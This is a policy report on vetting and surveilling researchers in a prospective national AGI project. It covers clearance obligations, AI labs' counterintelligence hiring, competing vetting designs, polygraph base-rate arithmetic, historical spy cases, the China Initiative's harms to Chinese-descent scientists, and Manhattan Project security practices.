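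Continuous vetting began with people who handle the government's most sensitive information, but officials have extended it to many who never see a classified document. The Performance Accountability Council plans to offer it for low-risk workers by September 2027 and enroll the entire federal workforce a year later. Enrollment had reached 78% by the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Continuous vetting is an example of a security measure spreading beyond the group it was built for, although everyone enrolled works for the government in some form and knows about the vetting.

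Wen would also have duties for as long as she held her clearance. Under a companion directive to the thirteen guidelines, cleared people must report private foreign travel in advance, and report new close relationships with foreigners. To visit her parents, Wen would have to give her security office an itinerary. If she started dating a Canadian, she might have to give it his name. The directive also makes cleared people part of the monitoring by telling them to report certain worrying behavior by cleared colleagues, including apparent alcohol abuse or unexplained wealth.

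At work, a researcher would use monitored computers. President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programs in Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after a soldier gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. On classified networks, security staff can record keystrokes, capture screens, keep copies of files and read messages, including those her colleagues send her. Agencies can keep the records of an insider-threat inquiry for 25 years after closing it.

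An intelligence analyst can do some work on ordinary machines, but in an AGI project sealed off from the internet, Wen would do almost everything on a monitored network. She would presumably also use the project's own models all day, so its security staff could read every half-formed idea and personal question she typed.

The last restriction is on what Wen publishes. People with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence agree to submit writing on related subjects for government review, even after they leave. This matters to most officials when they write a memoir, but it could cover every conference paper an AI researcher writes, and Wen's co-authors outside the project would have to wait for the reviewers too. She might leave after five years with no public record of her work, which would make it harder to find another job.

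### What AI labs already do

As far as is publicly known, no lab puts its whole research staff through anything like this. The government has offered to help with part of it. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". Under Section 4(c), these partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The public text doesn't specify which employees the government would check, what criteria it would use, or what would happen to the records.

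The memo also bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This wouldn't protect someone like Wen from vetting, because it applies only to what agencies do with AI, and vetting her with her consent is lawful anyway. The memo also gives her no right she could enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memo only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

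Meanwhile the labs have been hiring former spies and investigators. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, as Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. The figures come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and run only to mid-November. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

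Some of the 33 hires watch their colleagues, but others may spend their time on hackers and fake applicants. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which they watch the company's own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

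OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Restricting access to rooms intrudes much less on people's lives than requiring them to list their friends. The public record is much less clear about how far the labs look into employees' messages, travel or relationships.

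Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that applicants using false identities have targeted it and will probably continue to. It also warns that states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Closer checks at hiring may catch false identities, but the risk of later pressure is the argument for continuing to monitor people who were honest when they joined.

### Three designs for vetting an AI lab

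The current proposals differ mainly in how much of what Wen went through they would keep. Gekker and colleagues describe both full clearances and "clearance-like" checks. Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026) proposes a version based on export-control rules.

| Design | How it would work | Who would be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearances | The government investigates researchers and decides who is eligible, as it does for weapons contractors | Nearly everyone without US citizenship, and citizens who fail |
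| "Clearance-like" checks | A lab or the government uses parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance | Anyone who fails the chosen checks; citizenship need not decide it |
| Risk-based vetting | The lab looks harder at people whose access could do more damage | Mainly Chinese citizens, from certain kinds of work |

Full clearances would also benefit labs. Gekker and colleagues point out that companies without cleared staff can't bid on classified contracts or see classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from them. But the government would also have to approve each lab's facilities, and the clearance system is slow to take in outsiders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing clearance procedures don't adequately support bringing in AI experts quickly in a crisis.

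The main drawback would be the loss of researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also cite a finding by MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

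Neither number is the share that a clearance rule would exclude, because many of these people have become citizens and some Americans study abroad. If a team of 100 matches the 70% figure and half of those 70 are citizens, the project would lose the other 35 before any background checks began. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, and it will vary between labs, which don't publish the citizenship of their staff.

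Clearance-like checks could keep many of the 35, but they could be nearly as intrusive as a full clearance. Gekker and colleagues want vetting to cover finances, foreign contacts and preferences, criminal history, drug use and social media, with regular updates. The experts they consulted ranked this tenth among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness. It is still unclear what legal authority would let labs use parts of a government process for unclassified work.

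Khawam and Schnabel would exempt most employees from extensive vetting. They start from a rule that treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Chipmakers and defense contractors have complied with it for decades by controlling who can see what. Under the proposal for AI labs, most staff would have only their immigration status and government watch lists checked. People who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also be asked about their travel and continuing foreign contacts. Only the few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would be assessed against something like the thirteen guidelines, with continuous vetting afterward.

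Chinese citizens would be the hardest to include even in this design. A lab would have to keep some of them away from controlled technology until it got an individual license. The policy is to refuse licenses for military technical data. Khawam and Schnabel expect that labs would have to keep Chinese citizens out of some weapons-related tests, but could still let them use frontier models in general.

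The export rules would treat Wen quite differently than the clearance system would. They count a Canadian on a work visa as a foreign person, but not Wen, who is a citizen, or a colleague with a green card. If the lab based its checks only on export law, it could question the Canadian about his contacts and miss Wen, whose parents live under the government it worries about most. If it asked Wen the same questions because of her birthplace, it would risk discriminating against her. Vetting everyone in the most sensitive jobs, regardless of nationality, seems fairer and better aimed at the threat.

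California law requires an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background to disclose the investigation, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. An expert on economic espionage told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but Wen could lose her access because of a mistake she wasn't allowed to see.

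The government has already tried a cruder approach, restricting access by nationality. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. Until the department lifted the controls on June 30, the company's foreign researchers couldn't use its best models, no matter how thoroughly they had been vetted.

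### Proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, vetting under the presidential memo was voluntary for AI companies. The closest thing to a legal requirement that Gekker and colleagues identify is Section 1627 of a defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026. They describe it as a proposal for security rules, including rules on insider threats, for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. Such a requirement would apply to a lab through its contracts, so a lab could avoid it by turning down the work. If a national AGI project were run through contracted companies, the rule could cover most of its researchers.

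Some lawmakers would rather exclude people than vet them. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that eleven senators urged the energy secretary in January 2026 to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. They argued that vetting can't solve the problem because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and Beijing can pressure people overseas. They cited the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program, as a reason to act.

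If the senators are right about the pressure, their ban is too narrow, because Beijing can threaten Wen's parents whatever passport she holds. Extending the ban to everyone with family in China would exclude American citizens because of their relatives, and the US government would have to find out who those relatives were.

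## Does screening catch spies, and whom else does it catch?

Suppose Wen, the hypothetical researcher with parents in Chengdu, fails her polygraph. The chance that she is a spy depends on how accurate the test is and what share of the people who take it are spies. That share is usually very small, so most people who fail even a fairly good test will be innocent.

### Why most people who fail are innocent

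The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by a committee of scientists, gives the standard example. It describes a hypothetical case with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the committee thought real ones were. Examiners can treat small reactions as suspicious, which catches more spies but also flags more innocent people, or they can ignore all but the largest reactions. The last column below adds an invented test that still catches 8 of the spies but wrongly flags only 1% of innocent employees.

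| | Suspicious setting | Lenient setting | Invented better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 | about 100 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

The bottom row is the number of spies who fail divided by everyone who fails. On the suspicious setting that is 8 / (8 + 1,598), or about one in 200. More generally, let *p* be the share of employees who are spies, *d* the share of spies the test catches, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is then

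*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the council's example, *p* is 0.001, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, because 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees fail the test. If *f* were cut to 0.01, a person who failed would be about fifteen times as likely to be a spy, but more than nine in ten of those who failed would still be innocent.

Passing doesn't prove much either. On the lenient setting, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or about one in 1,245, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. The National Research Council warned that agencies failing very few people, including the FBI and the Energy Department, were probably missing most of the liars.

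An AGI project might attract more spies than a typical government laboratory. If a core team of 300 included three spies, the suspicious setting would flag two or three of them, along with about 48 innocent colleagues. Someone who failed the test would then have a 5% chance of being a spy. That might justify looking more closely at them, but it wouldn't justify firing them.

Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the one in the example. The council relied on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, in which the examiner knew exactly what to ask about. Screening questions are vaguer, and a trained spy may be able to control the reactions the machine records. There is also some evidence that honest people react like liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or expect the examiner to think them guilty, and Wen could well be such a person. The council advised agencies to use a failed test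 only as a reason to investigate further, and pointed out that, unlike in medicine, no more accurate follow-up test exists.

The Energy Department expanded polygraph testing after a spy scare at Los Alamos in 1999. It later cut the number of employees subject to screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

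### Seven people who got through

The same arithmetic applies to background checks, but nobody knows their error rates. The next best evidence comes from the cases of people who did betray secrets. Four of the seven below had access to the atomic bomb project, and the others worked for US intelligence or the FBI.

| Person | What screening looked at and missed | How he was found |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | British security had reports that he was a communist but cleared him, and the Americans relied on that. He was already spying when he arrived. | Codebreakers read Soviet cables that pointed to him in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. |
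| Theodore Hall, physicist | He was 18 when he reached Los Alamos, so he had little past to check. He approached the Soviets himself months later. | Decoded cables identified him. He admitted nothing to the FBI in 1951, and the government never charged him. |
| David Greenglass, Army machinist | Army checks did not stop him, although he had belonged to the Young Communist League. | Fuchs's confession led to a courier, who led the FBI to Greenglass in 1950. |
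| George Koval, Army technician | The Army missed that this Iowa-born soldier had spent most of the 1930s in the Soviet Union, where military intelligence recruited him. | The FBI pieced it together in the 1950s, after he had gone back. Russia honored him publicly in 2007. |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA officer | He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while spying. The CIA was slow to question his sudden wealth. | Investigators matched his bank deposits to meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in 1994. |
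| Robert Hanssen, FBI agent | He kept his clearance through two decades of intermittent spying, and the FBI never gave him a polygraph. | The FBI bought a Russian intelligence file containing his voice and fingerprints, and arrested him in 2001. |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | He had a Top Secret clearance, and a reinvestigation in 2011 raised no obstacle. | He named himself in June 2013, days after newspapers began publishing what he had leaked. |

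Snowden is a different kind of case, because he gave documents to journalists and no public evidence shows that he was working for a foreign state at the time. He still belongs on the list because a project's managers would want to stop leakers as well as spies.

A strict rule against communists would have kept out Fuchs and probably Greenglass. This is the best historical argument for loyalty screening, but the same rule would have excluded many physicists who never passed on secrets. It also would not have stopped Hall, who had little or no record. The Army could have stopped Koval by establishing where he had been living, without asking about his opinions.

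Routine vetting didn't expose any of the seven. The Hanssen case also shows how hard it is for an innocent suspect to clear his name. Before the FBI bought the Russian file, its investigators had settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, as the spy. He passed a polygraph, which some of them took as a sign of his training, and the CIA kept him out of his job for more than a year.

### Most spies turn after they get a clearance

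Famous spies are an unrepresentative sample, partly because those who were caught quickly never became famous. The Defense Department has paid for broader studies. One of them, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), used public records on 150 people and found that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. About a quarter of the 150 held no clearance when they began spying, so most of the rest turned after the government had cleared them.

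At least six spies got or kept a clearance while already spying. In 1986, after ten years of spying, James Clark lied about his long involvement in radical and communist groups and received a Secret clearance. The Army reaffirmed it in 1992. Herbig and Wiskoff argue that the government should spend less on screening newcomers and more on rechecking people it already trusts, which is roughly what continuous vetting now does.

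A later study, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), counted 67 people who began spying after 1990, 43% of whom had no clearance when they started. Since the 1940s, 62 people had started without one, and about a third of those worked through an accomplice with access. Screening employees can't directly catch their spouses or friends. These figures give security officers a reason to look into spouses and friends too, so evidence that screening misses people can become an argument for more screening.

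The warning signs in a clearance file are weak evidence of espionage. Of the 150 spies, 80% had shown at least one of the problems that adjudicators look for, such as debts or drug use. Many loyal employees have debts too, and Herbig and Wiskoff say these signs can't predict espionage by themselves. About a quarter of the spies had recently gone through a personal crisis, but Herbig and Wiskoff point out that most people have some sort of upheaval in any eight-month period.

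Foreign ties are the sign that matters most for an AI project. In the same study, 44% of the spies had relatives, close friends, colleagues or business connections abroad, or ties to foreigners in the United States. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies who had such ties, but only 6% of those who didn't. This is decent evidence that family and friends abroad give foreign services a way to recruit people.

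Someone with foreign ties is still unlikely to be a spy. Suppose, since the true figure isn't known, that 20% of cleared employees have such ties and that one employee in 1,000 is a spy. If 44% of spies have foreign ties, the chance that an employee with such ties is a spy is 0.001 × 0.44 / 0.20, or about one in 450. Foreign ties would be an even less useful sign in an AI lab where most researchers have them.

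The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, built a wider database that includes commercial spying and noncitizens. It identified 1,485 spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 59.9% were foreign-born. Immigrants were overrepresented, but the 890 foreign-born spies amount to only about one a year for every million immigrants.

Screening has occasionally given people a motive to spy. In 1984, Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defense contractor Northrop, was deep in debt and afraid that he would lose his clearance and his job after an upcoming reinvestigation. He tried to sell secrets to the Soviets to pay his debts, and the FBI caught him. The CIA fired Edward Lee Howard after a failed polygraph revealed his drinking and drug use, and he took revenge by spying before he fled to the Soviet Union.

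The polygraph has had successes too. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, didn't pass a routine test in October 1995. That prompted an investigation of his travel and finances, and he was in custody by November 1996, after selling secrets to Russia for more than two years. The National Research Council thought that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, should treat a failed test this way, as a reason to investigate.

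Counterintelligence officers often do better by watching the foreign governments that buy secrets. Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an older training text from a Defense Department security center, reports that about 75% of cleared Americans arrested for espionage over two decades had volunteered to spy or joined a friend who had. Volunteers have to contact a foreign government, which puts them at risk of being detected. Of those arrested, 26% were caught by counterintelligence operations before they had compromised anything, and 47% were caught within their first year of spying.

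### Screening may deter people who never appear in the record

Defenders of the system can fairly object that these are records of its failures, since every spy who held a clearance had passed the checks. Out of 100 would-be spies, the records would include ten if screening kept out 90, and all 100 if it kept out none. We can't judge how well screening works from the number of spies who got through unless we also know how many people wanted to spy.

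Screening discourages some people from applying. A foreign agent with a false biography may decide that the investigation is too dangerous, and the prospect of another polygraph may deter an employee who is tempted to spy. The low rate of spying in the National Research Council's example could be partly the result of screening. The council accepted that polygraph tests probably deter some violations and prompt some admissions.

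A polygraph can deter people as long as they believe it works, even if it doesn't. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real. But officials who come to believe in the polygraph may relax other precautions, and evidence that the test is inaccurate will eventually weaken its deterrent effect.

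Nobody seems to have measured how much screening deters. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that many personnel security practices have only a limited basis in evidence, and that most known insiders of all kinds became threats after joining. Deterrence is a decent argument for checks that are cheap and hard to evade, such as confirming where an applicant has lived, but a much weaker one for intrusive checks, because the possibility of deterring someone could justify any amount of surveillance.

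### The people it drove away

Screening can also keep out people the country needs. Qian Xuesen came from China to study in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist Party member in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him for about two weeks and then kept him in the United States for another five years, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated.

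The United States let Qian go in 1955, during talks about Americans held in China. He went on to lead China's missile program. No public evidence shows that he spied for China while he worked in America. He might have gone home anyway, and China also got missile technology from the Soviet Union, so his clearance case can't account for the whole program. Still, the government had feared that he might help a communist state, and its treatment of him made that far more likely.

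Wen Ho Lee was born in Taiwan, became a US citizen and worked at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In the late 1990s, investigators believed that China had obtained details of an American warhead, and they focused on him. The examiner who gave him a polygraph in December 1998 reported that he had passed. FBI reviewers later looked at the same charts and disagreed.

Los Alamos fired Lee in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, none of them for espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling defense information. The judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him. Investigators never proved the espionage they were looking for, but they found that Lee had seriously violated security rules by copying large amounts of weapons code onto an unsecured network and portable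 tapes. They never recovered some of the tapes.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets. It charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many of these cases concerned whether researchers had disclosed their ties to China and did not allege that they had passed on secrets.

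Many of the China Initiative's cases against academics ended in dismissal or acquittal. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) reports that prosecutors dropped five cases against Chinese researchers within two days in July 2021. In September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee accused of hiding a Chinese appointment to get NASA funding. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, from APA Justice, a group that campaigned against the initiative, counted nine acquittals or dismissals among 24 academics and government scientists. In January 2022 prosecutors also dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT.

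The initiative did lead to several guilty verdicts, including some clear cases of economic espionage, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). A jury also convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who isn't of Chinese descent, of lying about his China ties and failing to report income from a Chinese university. His case is very different from a theft of trade secrets, so it makes little sense to count both as evidence of spying.

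Prosecutors may have been more willing to charge people of Chinese descent on weak evidence. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* examines a random sample of Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, covering 187 defendants, and finds that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as others. It infers ethnicity from names and allows for some benign explanations. According to MIT Technology Review, an update covering cases up to 2020 also found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely to be charged and less likely to be convicted. This is what you'd expect if investigators applied a lower threshold for suspicion to one group than to everyone else.

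The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, citing perceptions that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal. Thorp (2022), writing as editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, said in *The China Initiative must end* that the illegal activity it uncovered hardly justified the program.

Its effects went well beyond the people charged. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) analyzed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, taken between December 2021 and March 2022. More than a third felt unwelcome in the United States, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and almost two-thirds worried about working with colleagues in China (Physics World, *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*). According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 61% had considered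 leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants.

These percentages may be too high for Chinese American scientists as a whole. The survey used a convenience sample, so worried people were probably more likely to answer, and it ran while the prosecutions were in the news. People who consider moving also often stay. But Xie and colleagues also tracked the institutions that scientists listed on their papers. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China could explain some of this, and departures had been rising before the initiative started.

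Investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, seem to have done similar damage. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less afterward, and other researchers cited their work less. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said the investigations had hurt their research.

### Do these losses weaken security?

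Kai Li, a computer scientist quoted by Physics World, thinks losing talent to other countries is itself a national security problem. The suspicious polygraph described earlier flags 1,598 innocent people to catch 8 spies. If one in 50 of those innocent people left to work in a rival country, that country would gain about 32 experts. The one-in-50 rate is invented, but the test wouldn't have to drive away many people for the losses to matter.

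A spy who stays can do more damage than someone who emigrates, because he keeps sending new secrets while the emigrant's knowledge gets old. An algorithmic secret might be useful for only months. But the emigrant also takes his ability to invent new ones, which can last for decades, as it did with Qian. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent AI researcher, left UCLA in 2020 and now runs an institute in Beijing devoted to AGI. It's hard to say how much American suspicion influenced his decision.

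Whether screening does more good than harm probably depends on how many people a project screens. Checking a few dozen people who could copy the weights would put off few researchers, and missing one spy among them could be disastrous. Treating every researcher with family in China as a suspect looks much more likely to help China than to hurt it.

### Using AI to vet professors

The Pentagon funds university research, most of it unclassified, and has to decide which professors' foreign connections are a problem. A watchdog found that the Pentagon had two people overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards. In response, the Pentagon is turning to software, including AI, to do the screening (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). The Transportation Department also uses AI to look for grant applicants' links to foreign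 adversaries (Graham, 2026, *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*).

No error rate for the Pentagon's system appears to be public. One would be hard to measure, because too few funded professors have turned out to be spies to test the software on. Suppose that one award in 1,000 involves spying and the software catches 80% of those. If it wrongly flags 1% of the innocent awards, the two overseers would have about 290 cases to sort through, 270 of them innocent. If it did no better than the polygraph in the council's example, they would have more than 4,300 cases.

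Critics expect the software to make mistakes about what a partnership involved and when it took place. Under the Pentagon's rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China isn't enough to lose funding, so someone has to judge the details of each relationship. David Cattler, who ran the government's main clearance agency until September 2025, told Sternstein that automated tools are very useful for finding patterns but that human analysts should assess context and intent.

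People can also get the dates wrong when they judge foreign partnerships. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review their partnerships with foreign, mostly Chinese, institutions and end any problematic ones, or risk losing funding (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). A representative of American universities worried that the government would blame them for partnerships that began before it listed the foreign partners as a risk.

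## How did the Manhattan Project watch its own people?

Many of the physicists who could build an atomic bomb were refugees from enemy countries, and some of the Americans had been close to the Communist Party. The Manhattan Project needed them anyway, so the Army hired them and kept them under surveillance.

The fullest accounts are official. In late 1944, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, commissioned a secret history that is now online as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) later published the Army's own history, and the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* closely follows that history's chapter on security. Government staff wrote all of these, so they describe how the agents worked in much more detail than the experience of being watched.

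### From voluntary secrecy to Groves's own agents

Scientists started the secrecy themselves. In 1939 refugee physicists asked their American colleagues to stop publishing research on uranium fission. The Americans refused at first, but by 1940, with Europe at war, most agreed to hold back sensitive papers. That June a defense research committee took over the government's uranium committee. Its military-style rules included clearances for every employee and strict compartmentalization.

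The Army took over in 1942, when the work was spreading from university laboratories to industrial contractors. At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people. Colonel James Marshall, who first led the project's Army organization, set up a section to deal with personnel, buildings and documents. He asked the Army's intelligence staff for help with counterintelligence, and they assigned Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life.

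Lansdale asked each of the Army's regional commands to choose an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the local commanding general and intelligence chief. His own group worked in the Pentagon under the cover name Investigation Review Branch and in practice answered to Groves. The project added its own intelligence section in February 1943 and eventually had 11 branch offices from New York to Pasadena.

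Groves nearly lost control of this organization at the end of 1943, when the War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence, including the files on individuals, to other parts of the Army. Lansdale asked for an exemption and didn't get one, so Groves moved the whole unit into the project and made Lansdale his special assistant. The new detachment had 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents (Tagg 2013, *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*). By January 1945 it had 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents, including some technical specialists, or about one for every 400 people on the project at its peak. The guards were separate, and the Army at one point authorized nearly 500 of them at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

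The FBI had a smaller part. An agreement between the agencies made Army intelligence responsible for the War Department's civilian employees and much of the munitions industry. Groves's agents used information from the FBI but ran the project's investigations themselves. Limiting other agencies' involvement meant fewer people knew about the bomb. It also made Groves responsible for both building the bomb and protecting it, so he could decide when a security risk was worth taking.

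Because the project was secret, hardly anyone outside it could check what its security agents were doing. Officials first briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives in February 1944, and four senators in June, because the project needed more money. When Congressman Albert Engel asked about rumors of waste in February 1945, the secretary of war and a colleague persuaded him to drop his objections in return for a promised visit. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it freed the project's managers from much of the politics of a normal public program.

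### Background checks, badges and compartments

Employees had a routine background check, and agents investigated further if it raised doubts or turned up too little information. Scientists who had recently come from abroad, especially from areas under Axis control, were typical candidates for further investigation. Wen, the hypothetical researcher with family in Chengdu, would have been investigated further too. But the project did not require citizenship, and its leaders weighed the risk of hiring someone against what that person could contribute. Groves wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

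At Los Alamos, everyone needed a clearance and a pass, and the color of a badge showed which areas its owner could enter. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a fence nine and a half feet high around the technical area, with an alarm and 159 floodlights. Inside the fence, night patrols still picked up about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away.

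Compartmentalization was most extensive under the Army, which instructed managers to organize employees into small teams that didn't discuss their work with other teams. The project split up factory blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one part, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what the materials were for. At one of the uranium plants, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

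An agreement of June 1943 limited what Los Alamos could discuss with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was developing the reactors that would produce plutonium. The two laboratories could exchange information only if it would help the work at both. The agreement listed the people who could take part and barred discussion of production reactors, weapons and timetables. Los Alamos needed the production schedules to plan its work, but Groves wouldn't let the scientists discuss them.

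J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, got an exception for discussions within his laboratory. He argued that scientists had to talk freely to each other, and in return he accepted tighter controls on their contact with the outside world. They could attend a weekly colloquium on problems from across the laboratory. Groves thought it revealed too much about the project, but agreed to let it continue if technicians and other non-scientists stayed away.

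### Letters, telephones and undercover agents

From December 1943, Army censors read all personal mail to and from Los Alamos. Residents mailed their letters unsealed, and a censor either sealed and forwarded them or returned them. Security staff also listened to some long-distance calls and reviewed every telegram. At first, residents could leave the area only in an emergency. In fall 1944 the Army began allowing local trips, though not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and intelligence agents in nearby towns helped enforce the limits. The Nuclear Museum says the project's other two secret cities, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, also had some mail censorship, but there are fewer records of it.

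Reports of suspected espionage increased in 1943, and Groves responded by placing undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants. They set up listening posts and went through suspects' records, while permanent surveillance squads followed suspects and their contacts. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Another took a job as a bellhop and was promoted to bell captain within months, according to a page of the project's history reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Agents also borrowed street photographers' equipment and got nightclub photographers to take pictures for them. At Oak Ridge, security officers recruited ordinary workers as informants and had them mail their reports to a fictitious insurance company.

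Some surveillance looked like protection. Agents accompanied Oppenheimer and three other leading scientists almost everywhere as bodyguards, and often as drivers. The agents could protect them while also reporting on whom the scientists met.

The project's own history gives the number of cases, which the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports:

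| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Classified information reaching unauthorized people | More than 1,500 |
| General "subversive" investigations | More than 1,000 |
| Suspected sabotage | About 200 |
| Suspected espionage | About 100 |

Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents. An employee who talked too much usually got a reprimand, a reminder about the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again. Investigators looked into every unexplained breakdown as possible sabotage but never established that an enemy agent had caused one. When they found nails driven through power cables at Oak Ridge, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

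There were about ten investigations of subversion for every suspected case of espionage. Some of them may have concerned conduct, but the National Counterintelligence Center describes many of the project's cases as allegations of disloyalty or of ties to groups with subversive ideologies. The wartime project was therefore already screening for loyalty on a large scale. The Center also says that investigations found about a hundred "instances" of espionage, but the project's history reports only suspected cases.

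### Relatives, neighbors and newspapers

Every letter a censor opened had a sender or recipient outside the project. Pat Krikorian, who worked at Los Alamos, stopped writing to her brother for the rest of the war after her commanding officer found out about an incident involving him. McClenahan adds in *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos* that Krikorian later learned her brother had a friend who used to live in the area. He had presumably guessed where she was.

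The Army tried to control where some families lived. It told one junior naval officer at Los Alamos that his wife had to live at least 100 miles away. She moved into a nearby canyon anyway, and the couple went out on Sundays so that security staff wouldn't notice them.

Agents went undercover in nearby communities to find out what people were saying about the sites, according to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment Ensures Success of Manhattan Project*. At Hanford, where the government was taking people's land, officers gave talks to local clubs to counter hostile rumors. They wanted the community's goodwill partly because angry neighbors attract attention. Films, handbills, payroll inserts and telephone stickers reminded employees about secrecy.

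In 1943 agents even investigated sermons in which several Protestant ministers in the South had compared the power of God with the energy in a small amount of uranium-235. The agents traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless.

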